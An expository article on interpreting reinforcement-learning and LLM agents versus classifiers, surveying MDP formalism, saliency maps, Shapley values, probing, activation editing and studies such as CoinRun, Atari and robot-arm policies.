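# Why interpreting sequential decision makers differs from interpreting classifiers

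## Classifiers, sequential decision makers and the tools for looking inside them

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning research that tries to explain why a trained neural network produces its outputs. Some researchers change the input and measure how the output changes. Others study the network's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. Most of the standard methods come from work on networks that give one answer and stop, such as a classifier that labels a photograph "cat". *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making* (Baier, Keane and colleagues, 2026) attributes this partly to DARPA, the US defence research agency, whose explainable-AI programme shaped the field's early priorities and emphasised such systems.

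Unlike classifiers, many current AI systems act many times in a row, such as a network that plays a video game or a language model that operates a web browser. Each action changes what the system receives next, and hundreds of steps may pass before anybody can tell whether the run succeeded. Researchers disagree about how well the older methods explain such systems.

### One answer, or a loop

A classifier is a function $f$ that takes one input $x$ and returns one label. Its makers train it by supervised learning, in which they collect inputs, attach the correct label $y$ to each, and adjust the network until $f(x)$ matches $y$ as often as possible. This setup makes a classifier's behavior relatively easy to explain. Each input comes from a fixed dataset, so the classifier's answers don't affect the inputs that follow. The correct label is also recorded, so a mistake is easy to find and belongs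 to one input.

A sequential decision maker runs in a loop, where it receives an observation and takes an action that helps determine the next observation. Baier and colleagues define sequential decision-making as an agent (whatever does the choosing) making a series of related decisions over time in pursuit of some goal, where earlier decisions, current observations and projected future states may all influence each choice. When such a system learns from rewards, the feedback is less informative than a label, because a reward measures how well things went after an action but does not identify the action that would have been best.

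Formally, a classifier is the loop run once. Baier and colleagues accept this, though they find the one-step case less interesting to explain. The survey *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) makes the same distinction in the training of language models. In the older kind of fine-tuning, an episode (one complete run) consists of one prompt and one response, so the number of steps, or horizon, is $T=1$. For an agent, $T>1$, and the action at one step affects the state at the next.

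### The loop in symbols

The usual formal model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states $\mathcal{S}$, a set of actions $\mathcal{A}$, a transition function $P$, a reward function $R$ and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. At step $t$ the agent takes action $a_t$ in state $s_t$. The environment returns a reward $r_t$ and moves to state $s_{t+1}$ with probability $P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$.

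A state is Markov if, given that state and the current action, the earlier history adds nothing to a prediction of what comes next. A still frame from a platform game does not show whether the character is rising or falling, so the frame alone is not a Markov state. *Understanding RL Vision*, a 2020 article by Hilton and colleagues, studies a network that plays the platform game CoinRun. The character's velocity is painted into the corner of every frame to supply this missing information.

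Often no such trick is available, and the agent receives only part of the state. In *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998) describe a robot in an office building whose moves sometimes overshoot and whose sensors sometimes register a corridor as a corner. Their model, the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), adds a set of possible observations $\Omega$ and a function $O(o\mid s',a)$, the probability of observing $o$ after action $a$ has led to state $s'$. The robot needs memory because, if it mapped its latest observation straight to an action, it would do the same thing in every corridor that looked alike.

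Memory can take the form of a belief state, which assigns a probability to each state the world might be in. Kaelbling and colleagues give the example of a robot in a row of four squares. The third square is the goal, and the other three look identical. The robot starts on one of those three with equal probability, and each move goes the intended way nine times in ten. After two attempts to move east without meeting the goal, the probability that the robot is on the easternmost square rises from 0.333 to 0.736. Its current observation is the same as at the start, so the change comes entirely from the history.

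A few more quantities complete the vocabulary. The policy $\pi(a\mid s)$ is the rule, usually a neural network, that gives the probability of each action in each state. Under partial observation the policy can depend on the history, and *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) writes it that way for agents built on language models:

$$a_t\sim\pi(\cdot\mid h_t),\qquad h_1=(o_1),\qquad h_t=(h_{t-1},a_{t-1},o_t).$$

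The history $h_t$ grows by one action and one observation at every step. A trajectory is the full record of one run, $\tau=(s_0,a_0,r_0,s_1,a_1,r_1,\dots)$, with observations in place of states where the agent has no access to the states. The return from step $t$ is the discounted sum of the rewards from there on:

$$G_t=\sum_{k\ge 0}\gamma^k r_{t+k}.$$

Kaelbling and colleagues interpret the discount as a chance of $1-\gamma$ that the run stops after each step, which has the same effect on the expected total.

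The state value and the action value are expected returns, and the advantage is the gap between them:

$$V^\pi(s)=\mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t\mid s_t=s]$$

$$Q^\pi(s,a)=\mathbb{E}[r_t+\gamma V^\pi(s_{t+1})\mid s,a]$$

$$A^\pi(s,a)=Q^\pi(s,a)-V^\pi(s)$$

The second line splits the expected return into the reward for the action and the discounted value of the state it leads to. The subscript on the expectation in the first line means that the average is over runs in which the policy $\pi$ picks the later actions, so a value depends on both the environment and the policy. The same state can have a high value under a competent policy and zero value under a bad one.

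### A key and a door

Suppose an agent can pick up a key at step 0 and reaches a locked door at step 5. Opening the door gives a reward of 1, all other rewards are 0, and $\gamma=0.9$. If the policy always opens the door when it has the key, then picking up the key has an action value of $0.9^5\approx0.59$, while skipping it has a value of 0.

No label marks picking up the key as the correct action at step 0, and the immediate reward there is 0 whichever action the agent takes. In a supervised dataset, somebody would have labelled the opening frame "pick up". Here the reward comes five steps later, so the learner has to do credit assignment, which means working backwards from the reward at the door to the action that made it possible.

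The advantage of an action depends on the agent's policy, because it compares the action with what the policy would get on average. If the policy picks up the key half the time, the opening state is worth 0.295, and picking up the key has an advantage of 0.295. If the policy always picks it up, the state is worth 0.59 and the advantage of picking it up is zero, even though the key is just as necessary.

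Whether the example is an MDP or a POMDP depends on what the screen shows at step 5. If it shows whether the agent is carrying the key, the current frame is enough to determine the value. If it doesn't, two identical frames can have values of 1 and 0, and only a record of step 0 distinguishes them.

### RL agents and LLM agents

An RL agent is a network trained by reinforcement learning, which means by trial, error and reward, to act in an environment such as a game. One classic method, Q-learning, estimates the action values directly. After each step it nudges the estimate for the action just taken towards the reward received plus the discounted value of the best next action:

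$$Q_{\text{new}}=(1-\alpha)\,Q_{\text{old}}+\alpha\left(r_t+\gamma\max_{b}Q(s_{t+1},b)\right),$$

where $Q_{\text{old}}$ and $Q_{\text{new}}$ are the estimate for that action before and after the nudge, $b$ runs over the actions available next, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the nudge. In the key-and-door game, with a separate estimate for every state and action and all of them starting at zero, the first successful run changes only the estimate at the door. The next changes the estimate one step earlier. The sixth successful run is the first to give the key any value at all.

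Many game-playing networks use an actor-critic design instead, which has separate outputs for the policy (the actor) and the state value (the critic). The CoinRun network in *Understanding RL Vision*, for example, takes in one 64-by-64-pixel image and returns a probability for each available action and a single number estimating the discounted future reward. The only reward in the game is a fixed bonus for reaching the coin, so that number amounts to a time-discounted probability of finishing the level. The network was trained for about two billion steps with PPO, a widely used actor-critic algorithm.

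During training, when an action turns out better than the critic's estimate, the algorithm makes that action more likely in similar situations. When the trained network plays, the next action comes from the policy output alone. A researcher can apply an interpretability tool to either output, but an explanation of the value estimate may not explain the action.

An LLM agent is a large language model that acts through tools or an interface over many steps. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, 2026) breaks such an agent into parts. Perception turns a raw observation, such as a web page, into tokens, the word fragments that the model processes. Working memory is the context window, the text the model can take in at once. Longer-term memory is held in the model's weights and in any outside store it can search. Reasoning uses all this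 to choose an action, which the agent takes in the environment, and the environment returns a new observation. Another part compares the result with the agent's prediction and replans if necessary.

In their own experiments, the agent works on live websites. One task is to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on the car dealer CarMax's website. The model receives a list of the actions possible on the current page, and one valid reply would be to click the "Shop" link in the header. The page then changes, and the model gets a new list.

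An LLM agent often writes out some reasoning before acting. *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (2026) includes this step in the formal model: given a goal and an observation, the policy samples a passage of reasoning and then an action that depends on it, with a reward for completing the task only at the end of the episode. Generating this text adds an inner loop to the agent's outer loop of observing and acting. The language model produces one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next, so a single click may take dozens of passes through the network. The outer loop can also be long. According to *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), a trajectory may contain dozens or even hundreds of steps of reasoning, communication and tool use.

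### What the tools do

Many of the tools for interpreting RL agents were first built to explain classifiers. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025) reviews more than 250 papers, including many that use these tools.

A saliency map shows which parts of an input most affect an output. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, a 2018 paper by Greydanus and colleagues, made such maps for networks that play Atari video games. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2022) describes the procedure as blurring one region of the screen, running the network again, and measuring how much the policy changes. Repeating this across the screen fills in the map. The method assumes that blurring removes information without creating an unfamiliar image that the network handles differently. The map also covers only the current input, so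 it cannot show something that mattered three frames ago unless it is still visible.

Shapley values do a similar job with stricter accounting. They come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players. For a set of players $\mathcal{F}$ and a function $v(\mathcal{C})$ giving the payoff that a group $\mathcal{C}$ achieves, player $i$ receives

$$\phi_i(v)=\sum_{\mathcal{C}\subseteq\mathcal{F}\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|\mathcal{C}|!\,(|\mathcal{F}|-|\mathcal{C}|-1)!}{|\mathcal{F}|!}\left(v(\mathcal{C}\cup\{i\})-v(\mathcal{C})\right),$$

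which is the player's average contribution over every order in which the players could join. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, illustrate it with a parliament of 100 seats in which two parties hold 49 each and a third holds 2. Any two parties together make a majority and none has one alone, so each gets a Shapley value of one third.

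To explain a network, the players are the input features and the payoff is the network's output, but someone has to decide what the network would do with some features missing. Beechey and colleagues show how much this decision can change the explanation, using a self-driving car that turns right at a junction where a road sign gives a direction and a distance. If the car would choose at random without the direction, the direction gets a credit of 0.5 for the right turn and the distance gets 0. If the car would also have turned right given only the distance, each gets 0.25, even though the car's behavior with the full sign in view is the same in both cases.

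Their own solution is to average the policy's action probabilities over the states that match the known features, weighted by how often the agent visits them. These weights depend on the agent's own behaviour, whereas a classifier's would come from a dataset. If the policy starts visiting different states, the explanation of a choice can therefore change even though the agent still makes that choice exactly as before.

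The remaining tools work on activations. A probe is a small model, usually linear, trained to predict a chosen quantity from them. A researcher runs the network on many inputs, records the activations $h$ at one layer, labels each input by, for example, whether an enemy is on screen, and fits weights $w$ and $b$ so that $w\cdot h+b$ predicts the label. If the probe also predicts well on new inputs, the activations contain the information in a simple form, but the network may not use it. Researchers who use probes also assume that a direction in activation space keeps its meaning when the inputs change.

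Activation patching tests whether a model uses the information in certain activations by copying them from one run into another. Aghzal and colleagues cite the standard factual recall example, in which replacing "Eiffel Tower" with "Colosseum" in a prompt shifts a model's answer from Paris to Rome. If copying activations from the Eiffel Tower run into the Colosseum run changes the answer back to Paris, those activations carry the information the answer depends on. The two inputs must line up position by position and differ in only one controlled respect, because otherwise the copy brings over many differences at once.

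Steering is also an intervention, and it aims to change behaviour. The researcher finds a direction $v$, perhaps from a probe or from the difference in average activations between two sets of inputs, and replaces $h$ with $h+\alpha v$ while the network runs, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. If the behaviour changes as predicted, the direction has some causal effect on it. The method assumes that a direction found on one set of inputs has the same effect in the setting where the researcher applies it.

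A sparse autoencoder needs no target chosen in advance. It is a second network trained to represent each activation vector using a few features from a large set, and then to reconstruct the vector from them. Researchers try to name a feature by looking at the inputs that activate it. Aghzal and colleagues point out that the features reflect whatever is common in the autoencoder's training data, which for a language model is usually ordinary text.

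### Three views of the difference

One view is that the tools for interpreting classifiers can also be used on sequential decision makers. At any single step, a policy is still a function from an input to an output, and Milani and colleagues describe how to apply a classifier method to it by treating the state as the input data and the action as the label. *Understanding RL Vision* is an example of this approach.

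Baier and colleagues argue that explanations must cover behaviour over time, because a list of the features behind one action does not show how that action serves the long-term objective. They treat the decision sequence, the decision-making algorithm and the environment as separate things to explain.

The most recent view is that LLM agents need new methods. Aghzal and colleagues argue that realistic agent runs violate the assumptions behind patching, probing and other existing methods. *From Actions to Understanding* (2026) criticizes existing methods for working on single, standalone inputs.

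Much of the dispute is about where the reasons for an action are. When an agent picks up the key, its activations at step 0 may already contain an estimate of the return, or even some representation of the door and the route to it. A tool applied to that one step could then find the reason there. Alternatively, training may have produced only a habit of picking up keys, in which case the door explains why the habit exists but is not represented in the computation. The views also differ on whether a tool's assumptions about its input still hold when the agent's own earlier actions produced that input, and on whether a person asking "why did it do that?" wants to know about the step or the whole run.

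## The view that the same tools carry over

At each step of a run, a policy turns its input into a list of probabilities, much as a classifier does with a photograph. In both cases a researcher can change the input and rerun the network, take gradients, or read the activations at any layer. So a method that explains why a classifier gave "cat" a high probability should also be able to explain why a policy gave "jump" a high probability. Explaining a run of 500 steps would then mean applying the method to each step.

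The argument also covers what seems to set agents apart. The environment can affect the policy's output at step $t$ only through the observation, earlier steps only through the observation and the agent's memory (which counts as part of the input), and training only through the weights. So whatever connects the key to the door must pass through the computation at the step where the agent picks up the key. In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton and colleagues come close to stating this view when they expect a lot from "simply applying existing interpretability techniques, with attention to detail, to more models".

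### Saliency maps for Atari games

An early test was *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*. Greydanus and colleagues trained actor-critic agents with a recurrent memory on six Atari games and made two saliency maps for each frame, one for the policy and one for the value estimate. Blurring the current frame around a point $(i,j)$ gives that point the score

$$S_\pi(t,i,j)=\tfrac12\left\lVert \pi_u(I_{1:t})-\pi_u(I'_{1:t})\right\rVert^2$$

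Here $I_{1:t}$ is the sequence of frames so far, $I'_{1:t}$ is the same sequence with the blur in its last frame, and $\pi_u$ is the policy's output just before the network turns it into probabilities. Replacing $\pi_u$ with the value estimate gives the value map.

The maps sometimes contradicted what the researchers had concluded from watching the agents play. Their Pong agent beat the game's built-in opponent more than 95% of the time, often with a shot the opponent could not return. It seemed to lure the opponent towards the bottom of the screen and then aim for the top. But according to the maps, the policy depended on the agent's own paddle and very little else, not even the ball, while the ball approached. Greydanus and colleagues concluded that the agent had learned a precise series of moves that works because Pong is deterministic.

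They also tested the maps on a case where they knew the right answer. They added "hint pixels" to the top of the screen, which encoded the move a strong player would make, and trained networks to copy that player. Control networks got random hint pixels. Nobody could tell the two groups apart by watching them play, but the maps showed a clear difference in all three games tested. When 31 students judged a pair of Breakout agents, the share who picked the control agent as the more robust rose from 35.5% to 58.1% once they saw the maps. This is good evidence that the maps can find a cue a network relies on. It is weaker evidence about reinforcement learning, because these networks learned from an expert's moves as labels, the way a classifier does.

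In Ms. Pac-Man, where the agents played badly, the maps showed almost no response to the ghosts. This led the researchers to check the reward function, where they found the reason the policy ignored the ghosts. The agent received a reward of zero when a ghost caught it.

### Features inside a CoinRun agent

Hilton and colleagues went beyond maps of the screen by looking for features inside their CoinRun network, then editing the weights to test what they found. CoinRun builds each level at random out of walls, boxes, enemies, buzzsaws and lava, with a coin at the far end. The researchers chose a network without memory so that they would never have to visualize several frames at once. The single-step view is therefore true of their agent by construction.

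They began with attribution, which splits one output of a network into contributions from its activations. Write the value estimate as $V(x)=F(A(x))$, where $A$ computes one layer's activations from the frame $x$ and $F$ does the rest. The method they used, integrated gradients, scales the activations up from zero to their actual level and averages the sensitivity of the value estimate to each of them along the way:

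$$\text{attribution}(x)=A(x)\odot\int_0^1\nabla F(\alpha A(x))\,d\alpha$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplication entry by entry. The entries add up to $V(x)-F(0)$, the difference between the estimate and a baseline. Positive attribution is evidence that the agent will reach the coin, and negative attribution is evidence against it.

The layer they studied has 32 channels. They computed attributions for a few thousand frames, then used non-negative matrix factorization to compress the channels into a few directions. This standard technique approximates a table of non-negative numbers as a sum of a few simple patterns. They named each direction by looking at the parts of frames that activated it most. One direction responded to coins, another to buzzsaws and another to enemies moving left.

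With these features, the researchers could go through a run frame by frame. The agent fails about one level in 200, and they could usually work out why. In one failure, an enemy passed in front of a buzzsaw and hid it. The agent had no memory of the buzzsaw, moved too far to the right in mid-air, and hit it.

Hilton and colleagues also searched for steps where the outcome was much better or worse than the value estimate implied. At one step, the estimate jumped from 95% to 98% because a curved yellow-brown shape in the background had activated the coin feature. At another, it fell from 94% to 85%, mainly because the buzzsaw feature had responded to the agent crouching against a mottled background. They call these errors hallucinations. Each lasted a single step, too short to affect the agent's behaviour.

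The edits are the most convincing part. To blind the agent to a feature with direction $v$, they multiplied the next layer's weights by $P=I-vv^\top/\lVert v\rVert^2$, which removes whatever part of the activations lies along $v$. If the buzzsaw feature deserves its name, the edited agent should hit more buzzsaws and otherwise play as before. They ran each version on 10,000 levels and recorded the percentage that it failed, by cause:

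| Version | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Multiple or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Blind to buzzsaws | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Blind to enemies moving left | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| Original agent, invisible buzzsaws | 32.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Failures rose where they should have, though less for enemies moving right, probably because enemies can turn round. The last row shows roughly how much the edit missed. With no buzzsaws on the screen, the original agent fails 32% of levels, while the edited agent fails 13%, so the network must have other ways of detecting them. Repeating the edit produced at most about 50% blindness before the agent's other abilities suffered.

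Hilton and colleagues found these directions through the value output, yet removing them changed what the agent did. The policy and the value estimate share every layer of this network except the last, so both can use the same features.

### The diversity hypothesis

One classifier tool, feature visualization, failed on CoinRun. It starts from random noise and adjusts the image until it strongly activates a chosen neuron. This works well on a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. On the CoinRun network, it produced featureless clouds of colour in every layer after the first, and none of the variations that Hilton and colleagues tried made a noticeable difference. They think this is because CoinRun requires little visual ability. A network can recognize a buzzsaw from a small configuration of pixels, and such a shortcut behaves unpredictably on images unlike those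 in the game.

On this account, the tool failed because the training images were too similar, not because the agent acts in a loop. Hilton and colleagues generalized this idea into the diversity hypothesis, which holds that a network usually develops interpretable features at a given level of abstraction when its training data varies enough at that level, and doesn't otherwise. CoinRun varies the layout of objects, and the researchers could interpret the features for objects. The game has only a handful of visual patterns and a few simple rules, and they struggled to interpret the features in the layers below and above the object features.

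To test the hypothesis they trained networks on different numbers of levels, two networks for each number. Two researchers then rated eight features of each network. Averaged over networks and raters, the results were:

| Training levels | Unseen levels completed | Features rated interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 300 | 67% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
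| 30,000 | 99% | 85% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

All the networks completed more than 99% of the levels they had trained on. But in the network trained on 100 levels, the value estimate rose smoothly from start to finish, as if the network had memorized how many steps remained. The features the estimate was based on responded to irrelevant background objects.

The ratings are rough, ranging from 3.75% to 52.5% for the 100-level networks. The raters could partly guess the number of levels from the shape of the value graphs, and they stopped rating once the trend seemed clear. Those flaws alone are unlikely to explain a rise from 14% to 85%, but the result comes from one game and one network design, and Hilton and colleagues still call the hypothesis "highly unproven".

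### From a picture to an explanation

The main objection is that people read too much into saliency maps. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) reviewed 90 papers and found that 11 of them made a total of 46 claims about agents based on saliency maps. Forty of the claims offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour, and only three came with any further experiment. Eight were from Greydanus and colleagues, who ran no separate experiment on any of them. Another paper claimed that an agent playing the submarine game Seaquest had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy. It's hard to think of an experiment that could prove this wrong.

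Atrey and colleagues also point out that blurring or masking produces frames that the game itself would never show. They preferred to change the game using Toybox, a reimplementation of Atari games that let them move an object and then draw a proper frame of the result. They rewrote each claim in a fixed form: certain objects are salient, so the agent has learned a certain representation, which results in a certain behaviour. If the claim is true, the saliency should follow the objects when someone moves them.

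They tested three such claims on agents that play Breakout and Amidar, using the blurring map described above, an object map that masks one object at a time, and a Jacobian map that uses the gradient of the output with respect to each pixel.

In Breakout, strong agents often knock a tunnel through a wall of bricks so that the ball bounces around behind it. The tunnel is highly salient, which suggests that the agent has learned to aim at it, but Atrey and colleagues found that this saliency depended heavily on where the tunnel was. It weakened when they slid the bricks to the left and grew when they slid them to the right. Mirroring the whole scene, including ball and paddle, did not preserve the pattern either.

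Amidar is a game like Pac-Man, and its displayed score was often as salient as the player's own character. Atrey and colleagues froze the score, made it count down from 3,000, reset it to zero every few steps, or replaced it with random numbers. All four changes affected how much reward the agent collected, typically because it died early, while the saliency on the score followed almost the same course as before. The correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency never exceeded 0.29 for any type of map. (Their text calls nearly all the object-map correlations insignificant. By the p-values in their appendix, three of the four are significant but weak.)

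The last claim was that enemies in Amidar become more salient as they approach, because the agent has learned to avoid them. In the blurring maps, nearer enemies were somewhat more salient during ordinary play, with correlations between distance and salience of -0.19 to -0.32. When Atrey and colleagues moved the enemies, the correlations ranged from -0.13 to 0.13. Distance did not cause the pattern, but someone who only watched the maps could have concluded that it did.

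These results count against the explanations more than against the maps. The Breakout agent may have learned to aim at tunnels only where it usually digs them. In that case the map was accurate, and people generalized too far from it. Atrey and colleagues measured where the saliency went after they moved the tunnel, which does not show where the agent would have sent the ball. In Amidar the map correctly showed that the score mattered, since changing the score affected the agent's play, but it couldn't show how the agent used it.

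Part of the problem is specific to agents. People usually make a saliency map of a photograph to find out which pixels mattered for one label, but with agents they use the maps to support claims about luring, aiming or tunnelling, which take place over many frames. Atrey and colleagues recommend using saliency maps to find hypotheses rather than to confirm them. Six years later, *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still described the use of saliency maps in the field as primarily exploratory.

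### Predictions that can fail

Someone who believes the tools carry over can accept all of this. The objection applies to pictures that people interpret afterwards, whereas an intervention inside the network tests a prediction that may turn out false. If the edited CoinRun agent had started falling into lava, "buzzsaw feature" would have been the wrong name.

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) ran a test of this kind on an agent that looks for cheese in a maze. In training, the cheese was always near the top-right corner, and in new mazes the agent sometimes goes to that corner and ignores the cheese. Halfway through the network, they found that 11 of 128 channels seemed to mark the cheese's position. They then replaced those channels' activations with activations from other mazes. The most probable action at a crucial fork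 changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place.

The second figure should have been close to zero if the channels tracked only cheese, so their name is mostly but not entirely accurate. Mini and colleagues could also redirect the agent to some parts of the maze, but not all, by changing one of 32,768 activations. Moving the cheese itself worked better than any edit, which suggests that other parts of the network also track the cheese.

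*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) explains that interventions also have limits. If changing some activations changes the behaviour, this shows that those activations have an effect under the tested conditions, but not that they are the only mechanism or that the effect will persist on new kinds of input. The same caution applies to classifiers, but it matters more for agents, because an edit that changes one action may change every later observation, so a run can quickly leave the tested conditions.

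The strongest recent evidence for the view comes from research on robots. Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, trained sparse autoencoders on three networks that turn a camera image and a written instruction into movements of a robot arm. They used a fixed rule to give features names such as "gripper closing next", and kept a name only if it was true at least 90% of the times the feature fired in runs not used to choose it. In one network, OpenVLA, they then held single features at a high value for a whole simulated run. For 12 of 14 types of movement, this raised the share of steps in the named direction from at most 0.25 to at least 0.92.

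In another network, $\pi_{0.5}$, the same procedure moved the arm along the right axis but in the wrong direction. Keeping the feature for +x movement at a high activation cut the share of steps with that movement from 0.36 to 0.06. The feature's label had been accurate in recorded runs, so nobody could have found the reversal from activations alone.

The robot results also reopen the question behind the diversity hypothesis. Swann and colleagues had concluded that most features in such networks are memorized, meaning they fire only in a narrow set of runs or scenes, and that at most one in ten is general. Ahmed and colleagues attribute this finding to the method, which averaged each frame's activations into one vector before fitting the autoencoder. If they are right, features may sometimes look memorized because of how researchers extracted them rather than because the training data was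 narrow.

Explaining a whole run proved harder than explaining a movement. Ahmed and colleagues used the named features to detect failing runs, and their detector did about as well as one that used all the activations. But it relied on a record of how long each feature had been on and how often it had switched. Without that record, its score fell by 0.08 to 0.13 on two sets of tasks, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. When a language model diagnosed each failure from the same features, it named the right kind of failure in only 15 of 48 OpenVLA runs. Ahmed and colleagues attribute this to gaps in their list of concepts, which a longer list could fill.

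### What follows if the view is right

If the tools carry over, most questions about agents are questions about what a network computes in one step. To find the cause of a failure, a researcher could check the steps one at a time for an unusual feature or value estimate, as Hilton and colleagues did with the hidden buzzsaw. Features that affect the value estimate should often affect the agent's choices too, at least where the two outputs share layers. An agent that plans, as a network trained on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban might, should represent its plan in its activations before acting on it, so a researcher could read the plan with a probe and change it by editing the activations. The same methods should work on memory as on any other input. An agent's choice should also have the same explanation in any two environments that give it the same observation and memory, however much they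 differ in other ways.

The diversity hypothesis predicts that the tools will fail on networks with narrow training data, whether those networks classify photographs or play games, and that the length of a run will make no difference in itself. An agent that acts for hundreds of steps in varied surroundings should be easier to interpret than one that has memorized a hundred short levels. If the tools work less well as runs get longer, even for agents with varied training, that would be evidence against the view.

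## The view that the course of behaviour must be explained

Suppose a saliency map works perfectly on the agent with the key and the door. At step 0 the map highlights the key, and an edit inside the network confirms that the agent picks up the key because it has detected one. This explanation leaves out the door, so it doesn't show what the action was for or what the agent expected to happen next. It also doesn't show why a run failed, since the agent may have seen the key clearly and then run out of time five steps later.

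Making a map for every step doesn't fill the gap, because no single frame contains the connection between the key and the door. Baier and colleagues point to older research on automated planning, which tracked such connections explicitly. A planning program works from a model of the task and can record causal links between actions, whereas a policy network comes with no such record. For example, picking up the key makes "has key" true, and opening the door requires "has key" to be true, so the link shows what the first action contributes to the plan.

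### Three objects of explanation

Baier and colleagues distinguish three things that people may want explained. The first is the decision sequence, which includes the actions and states of a run, the alternatives the agent passed up, and whatever influenced it, such as its training data. The second is the algorithm by which the agent learns and decides. The third is the environment, which includes the agent's model of its surroundings, any mismatch between that model and reality, and how the designers set up the task.

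If the agent leaves the key behind during a run, one explanation, about the decision sequence, is that it walked past the key at step 0 and so couldn't open the door at step 5. Another, about the algorithm, is that Q-learning passes value back one step per successful run, and this agent had had only five successful runs. A third, about the environment, is that the door is locked and nothing else opens it. All of these can be true at once, but they suggest different repairs. A developer who heard the explanation about Q-learning would train the agent for longer, while one who heard about the lock might put a second key beside the door.

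The Ms. Pac-Man agent that ignored ghosts needed an explanation in terms of its environment, since the cause was its reward function.

Baier and colleagues concede that a classifier is a one-step agent. This limits what the view can claim, because there is no reason for every tool that works on one step to fail when a second is added, though a tool that works on one step may still fail on 500. They also make the reverse point, that a single-shot decision can always be described as one action in a larger problem. For example, a classifier labels a scan "tumour", and the label leads to a biopsy.

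Their paper is a short overview that grew out of a research seminar. It makes a good case that people ask questions about whole runs, but it contains no experiments, so it does not test whether existing tools could answer those questions if someone applied them carefully.

### Actions, returns and predictions

Beechey and colleagues formalise part of this argument. They keep the Shapley formula but change the payoff divided among the features, depending on whether the aim is to explain the agent's behaviour, its outcome or a prediction of that outcome.

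Let $s$ be the state in question, $a$ the action, and $\mathcal{C}$ the set of features the agent is allowed to know. The weight $p^\pi(s'\mid s_{\mathcal{C}})$ is the probability that an agent following policy $\pi$ is in state $s'$, given only those features. The payoff for behaviour is the average probability of the action:

$$v_{\text{behaviour}}(\mathcal{C})=\sum_{s'}p^\pi(s'\mid s_{\mathcal{C}})\,\pi(a\mid s')$$

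The payoff for the outcome is the return the agent would actually get:

$$v_{\text{outcome}}(\mathcal{C})=\mathbb{E}_{\mu}[G_t\mid s_t=s]$$

Here $\mu$ is a policy that uses the averaged probabilities from the first formula whenever the agent is in state $s$, and follows $\pi$ with full information everywhere else. Any change in the return must therefore come from what the agent does in $s$. The payoff for the prediction leaves the agent's behaviour alone and averages an estimate $\hat{V}$ of the state value, which may come from the agent or from an outside observer:

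$$v_{\text{prediction}}(\mathcal{C})=\sum_{s'}p^\pi(s'\mid s_{\mathcal{C}})\,\hat{V}(s')$$

A gridworld from Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, is small enough to work through by hand. It has four squares in a two-by-two block, and the goal lies just north of the upper row. Each move costs 1, reaching the goal earns 10, and there is no discounting. The agent starts in either of the lower squares with equal probability and always moves north, so its return is 8 from the lower row and 9 from the upper row. The features are its coordinates, $x$ and $y$. For the lower-left square, the payoffs are:

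| Features known | Probability of moving north | Actual return | Predicted return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 8 | 8.5 |
| $x$ only | 1 | 8 | 8.5 |
| $y$ only | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| Both | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| **Shapley value of $y$** | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

Without $y$, the agent could be in either row, so the best prediction is 8.5, halfway between 8 and 9. Learning $y$ lowers the prediction by 0.5 whether or not $x$ is already known, which gives $\phi_y=\tfrac12(8-8.5)+\tfrac12(8-8.5)=-0.5$. The agent would move north without knowing either coordinate, but someone who saw only this number might conclude that it relies on $y$.

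The self-driving car that follows road signs shows that a feature can also affect an action without affecting the outcome. At the first junction, left and right lead to the destination by equally long routes. At the second, a wrong turn takes the car off the map. With the same rewards as in the gridworld, the direction on the sign gets these Shapley values:

| Junction | Behaviour | Outcome | Prediction |
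|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Second | 0.25 | 2.5 | 0.25 |

The sign influences the car's choice equally at both junctions, but it improves the return only at the second. The prediction is lower at the first junction simply because the car is further from its destination.

Several earlier papers had applied Shapley values to an agent's value function to explain the agent. This can go wrong in noughts and crosses, where an agent that plays perfectly against a perfect opponent always draws, so the value function returns zero for every position. No square gets any credit for the prediction, even when the opponent has two marks in a row and the agent must block. The outcome calculation gives those two marks the most credit.

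Explaining the probability of a single action can mislead too. In one square of another gridworld, Beechey and colleagues found that $x$ contributed more than $y$ to the probability of the best action, yet the two contributed equally to the return. Knowing $x$ also made the worst action more likely.

These results are a problem for the claim that an explanation of an agent's choice depends only on its observation and memory. Nobody can calculate the outcome payoff from the network alone, because the payoff also depends on where each action leads. If roadworks made one of the two routes longer, the sign at the first junction would start to affect the outcome, even though the network and the sign were unchanged. A defender of single-step tools can reply that only the explanation of the car's return has changed, not the explanation of its choice. That is fair, but people often ask about a choice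 because they care about its result.

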